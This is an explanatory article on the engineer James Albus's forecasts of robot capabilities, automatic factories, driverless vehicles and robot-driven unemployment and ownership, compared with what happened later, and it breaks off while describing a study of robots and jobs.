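# James S. Albus's forecasts of intelligent machines, robot labor and their economic effects

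## Who was James Albus, and what did he predict?

James S. Albus (1935–2011) was an American engineer who led robot research at the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. From 1975 until his death, he forecast what robots would be able to do, what would happen to the workers they replaced, and who would grow rich from them. He trained in physics and electrical engineering and worked in the US space program from 1957 to 1973, nearly all of that time at NASA, where he designed instruments that measure a satellite's angle to the sun. He moved to the bureau in 1973, headed its Robot Systems Division from 1981 to 1996, and left in 2008.

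His work on robots grew out of a theory of the brain. In 1971 he published a model of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, building on an earlier model by the neuroscientist David Marr. His 1972 doctoral thesis showed that the model could learn to control a robot arm. By 1975 he had turned it into CMAC, a neural network that works like a lookup table, using the input as an address and returning what is stored there. In *A Computational Theory of Mind*, a late essay, Albus recalled that CMAC ran in milliseconds on the microcomputers of the day, fast enough for an automated forklift to learn to find and pick up pallets. With colleagues at the bureau he also developed the Real-time Control System, which breaks a job into layers. An order to build a subassembly becomes an order to join two parts, then to fetch one of them, then to reach and grasp, and finally a set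 of joint angles. Each layer compares sensor readings with the values that a stored model of the workplace predicts. In the 1980s the system linked the machines in an $80 million experimental factory funded by the bureau and the US Navy.

Albus knew from building robots what they could not do. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, commissioned a paper from him for a workshop in July 1981 and published it in *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982). In this OTA paper, he reported that the United States had only about 3,000 industrial robots (programmable machine arms that move parts or tools) and that most of them could not see or feel. A typical robot could return to within a twentieth of an inch of a point it had been through before, but it might miss by half an inch if a programmer had specified the point only by its coordinates.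 Workers therefore had to lead each robot through each job by hand, which for small batches took longer than doing the job themselves. The dates in Albus's forecasts depend on how long such obstacles would last, which he could not tell from knowing what they were.

Albus also had a stake in his forecasts. He told the workshop that robots would not noticeably raise industrial productivity without a national research effort 10 to 100 times larger than any so far. The laboratories he listed included his own bureau, which then received about $1.5 million a year for robot research. He suggested that the most important obstacle to robots might be voters' doubts about deploying them quickly, which he traced to the fear of losing jobs. His claims that progress would be slow on present budgets and that jobs were safe both helped the case for funding his field. By 2011 his incentive had changed. He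 was then arguing for a plan to spread the ownership of capital, and his main argument was a grim forecast of life without it. These incentives are a reason to check his reassurances about jobs as carefully as his promises about machines, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

### The writings

Albus published forecasts, or work bearing on them, over 36 years:

- April 1975: *The Economics of the Robot Revolution*, an article in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*.
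- 1976: *Peoples' Capitalism*, a book under his name for an economy in which every citizen draws dividends from publicly financed investment.
- 1981: *Brains, Behavior, and Robotics*, a book.
- February 1982: the OTA paper, whose own title is *Industrial Robot Technology and Productivity Improvement*.
- 1983 to 1990: three articles for engineers, *Robotics: Challenges to Present-Day Technology* (1983), *Robotics – Past, Present, and Future* (1985) and *Robotics: Where Has It Been? Where Is It Going?* (1990).
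- 2001: *Engineering of Mind*, a book on how to build intelligent machines.
- November 2011: *Path to a Better World*, a book that came out seven months after his death.

The detailed evidence comes from the full text of the OTA paper and the opening chapter of *Path to a Better World*. Abstracts summarize the 1983 and 1985 articles, and Albus's own short description summarizes *Engineering of Mind*. Catalog entries give the dates of the 1975, 1976, 1981 and 1990 works but not their predictions.

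### From computer control to the ownership of machines

The engines of the Industrial Revolution replaced muscle, but employers still needed people to run the machines and manage the firms. In *Path to a Better World*, Albus attributed the prosperous middle class of the twentieth century to this need, which let workers bargain for good pay. He saw computers as a threat to that bargaining power because they replace the human brain in controlling machines.

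That step assumes that a computer can do what a controlling brain does. Albus's confidence came from CMAC, which had persuaded him that networks of neurons can carry out any computation that a computer can. Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor doubted that computers can, in turn, do everything brains can. They held that brains have abilities no computer had shown, including abductive inference, which means inferring a hidden cause from evidence. Albus replied that all perception is inference of this kind. A perceiving system guesses what is in front of it, predicts the next sensor readings, and adjusts its confidence in the guess as the readings come in. Control engineers had built such estimators for years. The reply does not fully answer the objection, because an estimator of that type only weighs possibilities that an engineer has already described to it. That may still be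 most of what running a factory requires. Albus concluded that machines would "soon" show high intelligence and would match or exceed people in many applications.

Once computers control the machines, factories can run with almost nobody in them. Albus used the term automatic factory for a plant where robots do most or all of the work that now needs human skill, including machining, assembly, inspection and tracking stock. In 1982 he described it as a future development. By 2011 he described largely unattended factories as already technically feasible and becoming economical.

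Most of Albus's forecast depends on his expectation that automatic factories would make the components of other automatic factories, much as machine tools already made machine tools. Each generation would then produce a cheaper and more capable successor, and the savings would compound. He took computers as his model. In the OTA paper he wrote that computing costs had fallen 20% a year over the previous 30 years, and he thought the cost of robots and automatic factories might fall as fast. At that rate, the cost after *n* years is 0.8ⁿ times the original, or about half after three years, a tenth after ten, and one eight-hundredth after thirty. He expected the price of goods to fall with the price of the equipment until it was only slightly above the cost of raw materials and energy.

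The comparison with computers is the weakest part of Albus's argument. He credited only part of the fall in computing costs to computers designing and testing other computers. Much of the rest came from packing ever smaller circuits onto a chip, and a robot arm that has to lift a car door cannot shrink in the same way. Bela Gold, an industrial economist who wrote another paper for the same workshop, had studied major innovations for more than 25 years and found that their economic effects almost always fell far short of expectations, because forecasters focused on one part of a much larger set of interactions. Albus did allow for delay at one point, writing that even with the research finished, converting American industry to robots would take several decades and many hundreds of billions of dollars.

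In the last steps of Albus's argument, machines take over production, and capital (the machines, buildings and other property that yield an income) replaces labor as the main source of output. Industry then needs a smaller share of the population, unemployment rises, and wages come under steady downward pressure. Even if goods are very cheap, people with neither a wage nor a dividend cannot buy them, so what people can afford depends on who owns the machines. Albus had reached this conclusion by 1982, when he wrote that if everyone owned the equivalent of one or two robots, everyone would be financially independent, with or without a job.

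His conclusions about unemployment varied. In the 1982 OTA paper, he called it an obvious but incorrect inference that fast productivity growth would put people out of work. "There is not a fixed amount of work!" he wrote, and he thought more could always be found as long as somebody could meet the payroll. In the 2011 book, he expected high unemployment to become normal if nothing changed. The two positions are compatible if they refer to different periods. The earlier one covered "the next few years and decades", when people would still have to design, build, install and repair the robots, while the later one concerned machines that could do nearly everything.

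### Two futures

In the opening chapter of *Path to a Better World*, Albus describes two futures and makes the choice between them depend only on how widely people own the means of production.

In one, the present system continues. A small group owns most of the capital, and businesses raise their profits by shedding workers. A few owners become fabulously wealthy, while wages fall, high unemployment becomes normal, and more people live in poverty. Economic growth also slows, because the workers that businesses dismiss were their customers too.

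In the other, ownership spreads until every adult draws a significant part of their income from capital. Automation then raises everyone's income, consumer demand keeps pace with what the machines can make, the economy grows rapidly, and poverty disappears. People still work for extra money or satisfaction, but nobody has to. Albus thought this would require a new public program, in which the Federal Reserve would supply credit for ordinary citizens to invest, and that the United States could reach such an economy before the middle of the century.

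The gloomy future contains two predictions. The first is that wages will fall and owners will gain. The second, about growth, also assumes that owners will not spend or reinvest enough of their gains to make up for the customers they have lost. Albus gives no argument for this assumption in the chapter. If owners invested their profits in new factories, the economy could grow quickly while most people fell behind, and Albus would be right about inequality but wrong about growth.

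Other researchers of the period also expected machines to drastically reduce the need for human toil, but were less alarmed than Albus. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, thought people should welcome the change, since most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He considered it a paradox that people feared it, and gave an economic and a psychological cause. Albus thought the fear was almost entirely economic, because people depend on work for their income.

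### What would count as being right

Albus gave dates for some of his forecasts, such as the totally automated factory, which he expected "perhaps around the turn of the century". A dated forecast can turn out to be wrong, and the only allowance to make in judging it is for the hedge. Being off by five years is a smaller error if he wrote "perhaps" than if he wrote "will".

Many more of his forecasts say only "eventually". In the OTA paper, Albus predicts that robots will eventually mine the seabed, learn from experience and pass their skills on to other robots. In the abstract of the 1985 article, he predicts that they will leave the factory and eventually reach service work and the home. Waiting can never prove such forecasts false, so Albus earns little credit when one comes true. It is fairer to ask whether events have moved in the direction he gave and in the order he expected. In long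 passages of his later writing, Albus asks readers to imagine a world without poverty, pollution or war, but these describe what he wanted rather than what he predicted.

Most of Albus's economic forecasts depend on whether some policy is adopted, so the condition has to be checked before the outcome. No country has adopted his ownership plan, so his forecast of a prosperous future remains untested. His gloomy forecast is easier to examine because its main condition, that ownership stays concentrated, has held. But it also requires intelligent machines to do most of the work of producing goods and services. Until they do, rising inequality or slow growth may have causes unrelated to robots, and low unemployment does not refute the forecast.

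Research funding similarly complicates the technical forecasts. Albus said that robotics needed far more funding than it was getting, so a defender could blame the budget for any technology that arrived late. But that defense doesn't apply to what he said in 1982 he expected on the trends of the day, because he was already assuming that support for research would grow "but not dramatically".

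## When did he expect robots to master each kind of work, and when did they?

Most of Albus's dates appear in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) paper, and they were cautious for 1981. In the same volume, OTA staff reported that some computer scientists thought they could have a flexible, intelligent robot on the market before 1990, given enough research money. It would move freely around a cluttered place and do many different jobs on command. The staff thought robots that could see, feel and obey an order such as "Assemble that pump!" might be one or two decades away. Albus thought truly intelligent, highly skilled robots were "many years, perhaps several decades" away. His forecast was the closest of the three, and he based it on a list of what robot builders did not yet know how to do.

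### The obstacles

The list had eight headings. The first two were mechanical, since robots were inaccurate and also slow and heavy, with most able to lift only about a tenth of their own weight. The third was sensing, and the fourth was control, because a robot has to use some sensor readings within a few milliseconds to steer a fine movement, while recognizing an object can take seconds. Robots also lacked a three-dimensional model of their workplace for predicting what they would encounter, and shop-floor workers had no way to instruct them without writing programs. Machines from different makers had no standard way to exchange data. Finally, most robots could not move around because they were bolted to the floor.

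Albus thought careful engineering might be enough to fix the mechanical faults, but that most of the other problems needed fundamental research. That was a good division, since engineers learned to measure and correct each arm's errors, and manufacturers agreed on standards for exchanging data. In *Robotics* (1984), Albus predicted that a few central topics would occupy researchers for the rest of the century. His undated abstract in *Research Issues in Robotics* lists the same eight problems as six, combining accuracy, speed and mobility into one. Most of them were still unsolved when the century ended.

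Sensing, especially vision, held robots back longest. *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving* (Albus, Evans and colleagues, 2003), a report to DARPA, the US military's research agency, repeats a rough calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that shows why. Finding edges and motion in an image takes about 100 computer instructions per pixel, or 100 million for an image of a million pixels. Moravec recalled that computers in AI laboratories stayed at about one million instructions per second through the 1980s, because falling prices led to more machines instead of faster ones. At that speed, this first stage of vision takes 100 seconds per image. Albus had reported waits of several seconds to several minutes.

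Faster computers alone did not remove the obstacle. In 2003, Albus and colleagues still called perception the biggest single problem in driverless vehicles. They estimated that two person-years would be enough to write the rules for driving, but that perception would cost $100 million or more. Machine vision improved quickly only after 2012, when neural networks trained on huge collections of labeled photographs overtook programs with hand-written rules. Control of robot hands has lagged even further behind.

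### Inside the factory

Albus was most confident about movement. He called carrying robots around a factory on rails, carts or overhead conveyors a relatively simple problem, and wrote that engineers would "undoubtedly" solve it in the 1980s. They did in the limited sense that carts following a buried wire became ordinary factory equipment in the 1980s. Volvo had already been moving car bodies through its Kalmar plant on driverless carriers since 1974. Carts that find their own way around obstacles became common only in the 2000s and 2010s, and most of them carry goods, not a robot arm.

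He also expected robots of the 1980s to find and load parts that nobody had lined up for them and, in some cases, to pick parts out of a jumbled bin. A robot at the University of Rhode Island had already picked parts from a bin in the laboratory, so Albus was forecasting how soon industry would use the technique. He allowed less than ten years, but it took about twenty. Robot makers began selling bin-picking systems with 3D cameras in the 2000s, mostly for bins of identical parts. Robots took longer to handle mixed goods. In a contest that Amazon held in 2015, the winning robot, from the Technical University of Berlin, took 10 of 12 items off a shelf in 20 minutes. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch that could handle about three-quarters of the types of items in stock. The delay mattered for the economics because Albus had thought that robots able to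 cope with loose parts might raise productivity by hundreds of percent. He reasoned that owners could put them into existing plants without redesigning production.

Albus gave an earlier date for arc welding, the mid-1980s, because a human welder in heavy protective clothing keeps the torch on the work at most 30% of the time. A robot can manage 90%, so it produces three times as much without welding any faster. Arc-welding robots did spread through the car and machinery industries in the 1980s, but people still had to set up the parts and program the path, which was economical only when the same weld was repeated many times. Albus thought robots that could inspect a job and determine where to weld were a long way off. Companies began selling them in the early 2020s.

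Mechanical assembly was harder, so Albus said only that robots "may begin" to have a significant effect on it by 1990. The Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts had tested robot assembly of a car alternator and found it only marginally economical, even after optimizing every phase of the job. Robots also had to compete with purpose-built machines, which were faster and cheaper for mass production, and with people, who were better at small batches.

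The forecast came true for small, standardized products. Japanese firms were assembling electrical goods with simple four-jointed arms during the 1980s, and Lewis, Fitzgerald and Liu (1996), in *Robotics*, listed assembly, welding, spray painting and machine loading among the jobs that robots did successfully. They also found that robots had lagged behind expectations in disorderly surroundings and in factories that made many products in small numbers. Albus had described this small-batch problem fourteen years earlier. Robot assembly is also limited in car plants, where robots weld and paint the bodies but people still fit most of the wiring, seats and trim. Elon Musk tried to automate far more of Tesla's Model 3 production and conceded in 2018 that it had been a mistake.

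### The automatic factory

Albus's boldest dated forecast in the OTA paper was that automatic factories would make parts for other automatic factories, perhaps around 2000. His own laboratory's $80 million experimental factory was a step toward that, and its longest-lasting result was a set of standards. Albus counted STEP among the standards that grew out of it. STEP is an international format for describing a product so that different companies' computers can read it, and aerospace firms use it widely. His control system was also used in a robot that smoothed the edges of turbine blades for jet engines. This work made progress on two of his eight problems, interfaces and control, but it did not produce a factory that could run without people.

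The Japanese robot maker Fanuc came closer. At a plant it opened near Mount Fuji in 1981, robots fed machine tools through the night with almost nobody present, and people assembled the parts by day. By the early 2000s, according to press reports, Fanuc had robots building other robots and could leave them unsupervised for up to 30 days. On a narrow reading, the forecast came true on time, including its prediction of machines that make machines. More recent plants operate on a larger scale, such as the phone factory Xiaomi opened in Beijing in 2024, where production lines run around the clock with almost no workers.

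But these factories succeed mainly by avoiding the problems on Albus's list. They make large numbers of nearly identical things, and their engineers design the product and the line together so that every part arrives in a known position. Bela Gold, the economist at the 1981 workshop, pointed out that such specialized production systems do not suit most manufacturing, which makes more varied products in smaller quantities. In most factories, robots have not taken over most of the work that needs human skill. Even at Fanuc, people design the robots, repair the equipment and handle problems the engineers did not anticipate.

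### Building sites, farms and homes

Albus thought robots would "probably" enter the construction trades in the 1990s as apprentices to a master craftsman. They would carry materials, position panels, cut boards and lay brick and block, and eventually stone. Japanese contractors tried robots on building sites in the 1980s and early 1990s, and German researchers built bricklaying prototypes in the 1990s, but none became a normal part of the trade. Around 2015 an American company, Construction Robotics, started selling a bricklaying machine called SAM, which works beside a mason who tidies the mortar, much as Albus imagined. In 2018 the Australian company FBR's Hadrian X machine laid the block walls of a small house in under three days. Such machines remain rare, so Albus's forecast was about 20 years early for the first commercial product and more than that for ordinary use.

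In the OTA paper, Albus thought it would be easy for robots to move around inside a factory, but said that movement on a construction site, under the sea or in space would take years of concentrated research. One of his examples was a shipbuilding robot that would climb over ribs and bulkheads and weld seams several hundred feet long. His date for construction seems too early even by his own account of what a robot would need to do there.

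In 1985 Albus predicted that robots would reach construction sites, shipyards, farms, mines and undersea drilling before service work and the home, but he gave no dates. Robots arrived only partly in this order. They were milking cows on Dutch farms by 1992, and driverless trucks were hauling ore in Chile by 2008. But the Roomba vacuum cleaner reached homes in 2002, well before bricklaying machines were for sale. A robot that cleans floors needs no hands and can bump into things without doing much harm. The skill a job takes and the harm a mistake can do turned out to matter more than how untidy the place is. Robots that do more in the home are still a specialist product. In September 2026, Robohub, a robotics news site, featured the maker of Stretch, a robot that helps people with limited mobility live more independently.

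### Hands, spoken orders and shared skills

In the OTA paper, Albus thought it unlikely that any robot would match the dexterity of the human hand before 2000, and he was right. He also correctly identified control as the main obstacle, writing that building a hand with jointed fingers was the smaller problem and that nobody had any idea how to control one. Engineers at the University of Utah and MIT built a four-fingered hand with 16 joints in the mid-1980s, but for decades such hands were much more capable than the programs that ran them. In 2019 OpenAI got a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, using a neural network trained in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. It finished one attempt in five with the hardest scrambles.

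With humanoid robots, building capable hands has since become a commercial problem. Robohub reported in September 2026 that China was increasing its commitment to humanoids and AI for robots, building on its manufacturing base. The work done by the first commercial machines is a better guide to their skill than a demonstration. In 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoids had spent months at a BMW plant loading sheet-metal parts for welding, which is close to the machine loading that ordinary robots were already doing in 1981. When another company, 1X, began taking orders for a household humanoid in late 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

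Albus wrote that robots would "eventually" take instructions in ordinary language, but he gave no date. He expected people to use much the same words and grammar with a robot as with a skilled worker. In 2022 Google connected a language model to a mobile robot and gave it 101 requests that a person might make in a kitchen. The system chose a correct series of steps for 84% of the requests and carried out 74%. A year later Google's RT-2 used a single network to turn images and written instructions directly into movements. This ability came from networks that had learned language from enormous amounts of text, whereas Albus had expected it to come from better programming languages and computer-aided instruction.

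Albus forecast that robots would pass on what they had learned, at a time when even a hand-taught program would not transfer reliably between two robots of the same kind. In 2016 Google had up to 14 robot arms practice grasping and pool the results of some 800,000 attempts. In 2023 Google and a group of university laboratories combined data from 22 types of robot, and a model trained on the data did about 50% better on average than the methods each laboratory had developed for its own machine. Albus was right that robots could share what they learned, but they first had to learn something worth copying, and for manual work that took another four decades.

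### Driverless vehicles

By the 2000s Albus was working mainly on vehicles, and his forecasts became bolder. In undated slides that accompany *Engineering of Mind* (2001), he wrote that the military could deploy driverless vehicles for convoys by 2008 and for scouting by 2010. He wrote that they could drive as well as people, on and off the road, by 2012, match human battlefield tactics by 2015, and outperform people by 2025. He concluded that "truly intelligent systems are imminent".

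His main evidence was the Army's Demo III trials, in which small vehicles with his control system covered more than 550 kilometers of desert, woods and mock streets. Albus stressed that they had needed no help for over 90% of the time and distance, but a vehicle that needs help for even a few percent of a journey is still far from matching a human driver. The 2003 report to DARPA described the vehicle's limits more frankly, calling it "badly nearsighted". Its laser scanner could detect the ground only out to about 20 meters, and could distinguish vegetation from bare ground but not much else.

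Albus and colleagues used several methods in that report to estimate when a robot would drive as well as a chauffeur:

- Extrapolating from Demo III gave about 15 more years at the current level of effort.
- A government driving-instruction manual yielded 1,339 relevant tasks. The group estimated that a robot would have to recognize about 1,000 kinds of situation to perform them, at a cost of $300–400 million. On current budgets, that meant two decades.
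- Computing power of a minimally sufficient kind would cost about $1,000 somewhere between 2007 and 2015.
- A poll of robotics researchers in April 2003 gave a median of 2020 in its second round, after the group had made the question harder.

With enough money, they added, it could happen within a decade, possibly as soon as 2010.

The poll did well. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, opened a taxi service without drivers to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. In 2025 it reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, which fits Albus's date for surpassing people. But Waymo chooses where its cars operate. The encyclopedia article *Self-driving car* gives city streets in Phoenix and San Francisco as examples, while Albus's definition of the goal included snow, mud and marshes hidden by vegetation.

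The cost estimate was much less accurate. Waymo alone raised more than $10 billion between 2020 and 2024, over 20 times what the poll's median respondent thought the whole job would take. This counts against the claim that more money could have brought success by 2010, because even with more funding than anyone had suggested, success came at about the time the researchers had expected on ordinary budgets.

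Some of the people polled also saw more clearly than Albus what was missing. In 2003, his group planned to have engineers describe the driving world to the computer, with about 10,000 states and 7,000 attributes of objects. Johann Borenstein of the University of Michigan objected that nobody can program in advance for an infinite number of possible exceptions. John Weng of Michigan State University thought a vehicle would have to learn the rest from experience. Sebastian Thrun, then at Carnegie Mellon, expected methods based on probability to be pivotal. Thrun later won DARPA's 2005 desert race and led Google's driverless car project. Modern driverless cars still use maps and some explicit rules, but they recognize their surroundings with networks that have learned from examples. Albus had invented a learning network himself in the 1970s, but his group's plan relied mostly on knowledge that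 people would write down.

His forecast for the Army failed. Albus wrote that a navigation system using his group's design would go into all combat vehicles in the future Army. The Army's lead contractors had already selected General Dynamics (2003) to develop the system for crewed and uncrewed vehicles, at an estimated $145 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) that the Army had intended the system for as many as 13 types of vehicle, began canceling those vehicles in 2009, and canceled the system in 2011, before independent testing.

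Shifting military priorities explain much of this, and Albus could hardly have foreseen them. But the technology was also unfinished. About 90% of the hardware and 75% of the software were complete, but the remaining software included the hardest parts, such as driving at the required speeds and safely following a soldier on foot. An Army review compared the system with six others, including Google's car, and found that it offered nothing unique in basic navigation. GAO noted that the reviewers took only ten days and ran no field tests, and that the Army's system was better suited than some rivals to rough ground and combat. Still, by 2011 Google had caught up in basic navigation without a military contract for the work.

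### The order of events

By 2026 Albus's broadest forecast, that machines would soon match or exceed people in many applications, had come true. AI systems were proving open mathematical conjectures and completing software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But robots still lacked the manual skill of a kitchen porter or an electrician.

Albus had foreseen that physical work would be hard to automate. The OTA paper praises the human body's two hands, mobile base and "fantastically sophisticated" vision, and it treats assembly and handling as problems for decades of research. There were also early signs that mental work would be easier for machines. The essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* recalls that the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks, yet took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks when connected to cameras and arms. Scientific American's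 *Artificial Intelligentsia* reported Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2030 alongside the remark that a student could probably still earn a doctorate for a robot that loads a dishwasher.

Albus did not conclude that robots' thinking might advance far ahead of their ability to handle objects. In 1982 he expected robots to need human programmers, designers and repairers for many years, perhaps decades, and he did not suggest that programming would be automated first. His 2001 slides listed the industries that would drive the technology, starting with manufacturing, construction and transportation.

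Albus's theory of intelligence probably explains the omission. He saw the mind as a control system for a body, and argued that symbols have meaning in such a system because each one stands for something its sensors can detect. On that view, it is natural to expect reasoning to develop along with perception and movement. But the first systems to reach research mathematics had no body to control. They learned mostly from text, which gave them a vast record of human reasoning, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. Nobody had made a comparable record of what hands feel and do, so robot builders have had to collect one themselves.

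## Did robots become as numerous as he expected, and did they take people's jobs?

American firms made about 1,500 industrial robots in 1981. In the OTA paper, Albus cited predictions that they would make 20,000 to 60,000 a year by 1990, which he treated as growth of ten to thirty times a decade. At that rate, he wrote, the country would be "lucky" to have a million robots in operation before 2000. He thought even a million would be too few to affect the productivity of the whole economy.

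### Forecasts and counts

Albus did not show how he arrived at a million robots. If production grew tenfold every decade from 1981 and no robot wore out, the stock would reach about 460,000 by the end of 1999, or about 2.4 million if production grew thirtyfold every decade.

Other forecasters of the time were just as hopeful. Paul Aron, an analyst at Daiwa Securities who wrote another paper for the Office of Technology Assessment workshop, expected American output of 21,575 robots in 1990. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, a study for an employment research institute in Michigan, expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots in use by then. Later counts by trade associations and the United Nations give the approximate outcomes:

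| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New US robots in 1990 | 20,000–60,000 (cited by Albus); 21,575 (Aron) | 5,000 |
| US robot stock in 1990 | 50,000–100,000 (Hunt and Hunt) | 40,000 |
| US robot stock in 2000 | 1 million with luck (Albus) | 90,000 |
| New Japanese robots in 1990 | 57,450 (Aron) | 60,000 |

Albus gave one million as the most robots the United States could hope to have in 2000. That was about eleven times too high, and even the whole world had only about 750,000 that year. But because he meant the figure as an upper limit, the error strengthens his point that robots would remain scarce. Differing definitions of a robot explain little of the gap. For the United States, Aron counted 4,370 robots at the end of 1980, against Albus's 3,000. Definitions mattered much more in Japan, where estimates ranged from 3,000 to more than 47,000 depending on whether they included simple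 transfer machines.

Aron's forecasts were roughly right for Japan but four times too high for the United States, although firms in both countries could buy the same machines. He had already described some of the reasons for the difference. Large Japanese companies guaranteed their employees' jobs and paid them bonuses that depended on profits, so workers had little reason to resist robots. Japanese managers were also more patient. At one Japanese company, robots raised total costs by 30% in the first year, when production fell, but by the end of the second year costs were 25% lower than with manual work. Aron wrote that similar first-year results had led many American managers to give up. American carmakers, the main customers, then cut their orders sharply in 1986 and 1987. Albus had concentrated on technical obstacles and research budgets, and gave less attention to whether factory managers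 would accept higher costs in the first year.

American firms first installed more than 20,000 robots in a year around 2011, two decades after the date Albus cited, and they have never come close to 60,000. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 34,000 new robots in the United States in 2024 and just under 400,000 in use. The world had about 4.7 million in use, including more than two million in China, which installed more that year than all other countries combined. China became the first country with a million robots in use in about 2021.

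### Why he thought jobs were safe

In the OTA paper, Albus cited inflation as evidence that more work could always be found. He took it to show that demand exceeded what factories could produce at current prices. This was weak evidence even in 1981, when American prices rose by about 10% while more than 7% of the workforce was looking for a job, so rising prices did not mean that employers wanted the available workers. Even an unlimited amount of work would not guarantee jobs for humans if machines could do the new work too. Nilsson, who drew on Albus in 1984, expected machines to do most of it.

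Albus also argued that jobs were most at risk in firms that failed to automate. He pointed out that a couple of thousand robots could not have put almost half a million American car workers out of work. He blamed the energy crisis and foreign competition, and thought more of these workers had lost their jobs because of robots in Japan than because of robots in Detroit.

Studies of individual firms largely support him on this. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021), in *Robots and Firms*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that those adopting robots increased employment by around 10%, while those that didn't lost jobs. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found the same pattern in France, but across each industry the losses at competing firms outweighed the gains at the firms with robots. A worker is therefore safer at a firm that automates,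 as Albus said, but part of that safety comes from shifting job losses to workers elsewhere. Albus's advice could protect American car workers from Japanese competition without protecting car workers in general.

### Could making robots replace the lost jobs?

In his most specific argument, Albus wrote that making robots would add jobs about as fast as installing them took jobs away, as long as sales kept growing by about 35% a year. An installed robot cost $30,000 to $80,000, which he took to mean 2 to 4 person-years of work somewhere in the economy.

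He gave no working, so the following calculation is a reconstruction. Suppose that each robot replaces *w* workers and takes *p* person-years to make and install, and that yearly production *R* grows at a steady continuous rate *r*. The number of robots installed so far is then *R/r*. They have replaced *wR/r* workers, while robot-making employs *pR*. The two are equal when

*p = w/r*.

The claim depends on growth because building a robot provides work once, but the robot replaces a worker every year. Robot-making can offset the jobs lost only while each year's production is large compared with the number of robots already installed. If that number grows 35% a year, a continuous rate of about 0.30, and each robot replaces one worker, building each robot must provide about 3.3 person-years of work to do this, which is within Albus's range. At 10% growth, it must provide about 10 person-years.

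Growth did not stay that fast. Going from 1,500 robots in 1981 to roughly 5,000 in 1990 is about 14% a year, and at that rate each robot would have had to provide more than seven person-years of work. The problem would be worse if robots became 20% cheaper every year, as Albus thought possible, because each new robot would then provide less paid work. Even if unit sales grew by 35% a year, spending on robots would grow by only 8%.

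Buyers' reasons for choosing robots are also evidence against a permanent balance. Aron reported that a Japanese robot of the type workers taught by demonstration cost 3.7 times a worker's annual pay in 1978, down from 12.1 times in 1970. On that simple comparison, which excludes installation and maintenance, the 1978 robot paid for itself in about four years on one shift or two years on two shifts. A robot that lasts longer than that saves more in wages than the wages included in its price. Spending the savings may create jobs, but not in making robots.

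Hunt and Hunt did the same accounting in more detail and reached a different answer. They expected robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 American jobs by 1990, or two per robot, and to create 32,000 to 64,000, about one for every three lost. The new jobs included those at robot makers and their suppliers, and those of engineers who install robots and technicians at the firms that use them. If sales had grown steadily to reach the robot totals they forecast, American firms would have bought about 11,000 to 28,000 robots in 1990, and each robot bought that year would have supported between two and three jobs. Hunt and Hunt therefore agreed with Albus about how much work a robot creates but disagreed about how many workers it replaces. A robot working two shifts can easily replace two workers.

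They also doubted that people who lost their jobs would get the new ones. More than half of the new jobs would go to engineers and technicians, while most of the lost jobs would be semiskilled or unskilled. They expected robots to replace 27 to 37% of painters in the car industry and 15 to 20% of welders. Albus proposed retraining, but he did not say how many welders could become electronics technicians.

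Both forecasts avoided the exaggeration common at the time. Hunt and Hunt quoted one prediction that the United States would have 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, and pointed out that this was more than all the engineering and science technicians it then had. Even the most optimistic people in the industry expected only 150,000 robots for them to maintain. The actual number of robots in 1990 was below Hunt and Hunt's lowest estimate. If each robot replaced two workers, those robots would have replaced about 80,000 workers, in an economy that added around 18 million jobs during the decade.

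Albus's larger hopes for the robot industry failed. He thought it would eventually employ as many people as the car and computer industries did in 1981, and that exports could create twice as many American jobs in robot production as robots took away. Instead, most of the leading American makers sold their robot businesses to European companies or closed them, and Japanese and European firms took most of the market. Fanuc, one of the largest, has only about 10,000 employees. Aron had reported that Fanuc's new plant needed 100 people, when a factory of its size would normally need 500, so robot-making was an early example of work that robots could take over.

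### From reassurance to warning

By 2011, when he warned of lasting unemployment, Albus no longer relied on robot-making to provide jobs. Economic conditions don't explain the change well, because American unemployment was about 9% in 2011 and had already been above 7% when he wrote his earlier reassurances. His concern about ownership wasn't new either, since he had proposed employee share ownership and semi-public mutual funds in the OTA paper. He also wrote there that consumers' purchasing power could always rise as fast as the output of the robot factories, but this is true only if consumers are given the money.

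Albus later mostly made explicit a condition he had passed over quickly in 1981. The good future in his 2011 book still has plentiful jobs and low unemployment, even with intelligent machines, because dividends give people money to spend. But he dropped the idea that the market would create enough jobs by itself during the change.

The warning has not come true so far. American unemployment fell below 4% by 2019 and was again about 4% in 2024. But the warning assumed that machines would be doing most of the work, and they were not yet doing so.

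### What happened where robots arrived

*Who owns the robots rules the world* reports that many observers dismiss the idea that robots destroy jobs as fantasy or "neo-Luddite nonsense". The share of American adults with a job reached its highest level ever, 64.7%, in April 2000, after two decades in which Albus and others had discussed the danger. This early history fits the observers' view, but 90,000 robots were too few to change a national figure much in either direction, so researchers have had to look at the places where robots were concentrated.

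In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared changes in employment from 1990 to 2007 across 722 American commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work. They measured each zone's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries with how quickly each industry had adopted robots. To avoid confusing the effect of robots with local American conditions, they used the spread of robots in European industries to predict which American industries would automate. They also allowed for other causes of job losses, such as imports from China.

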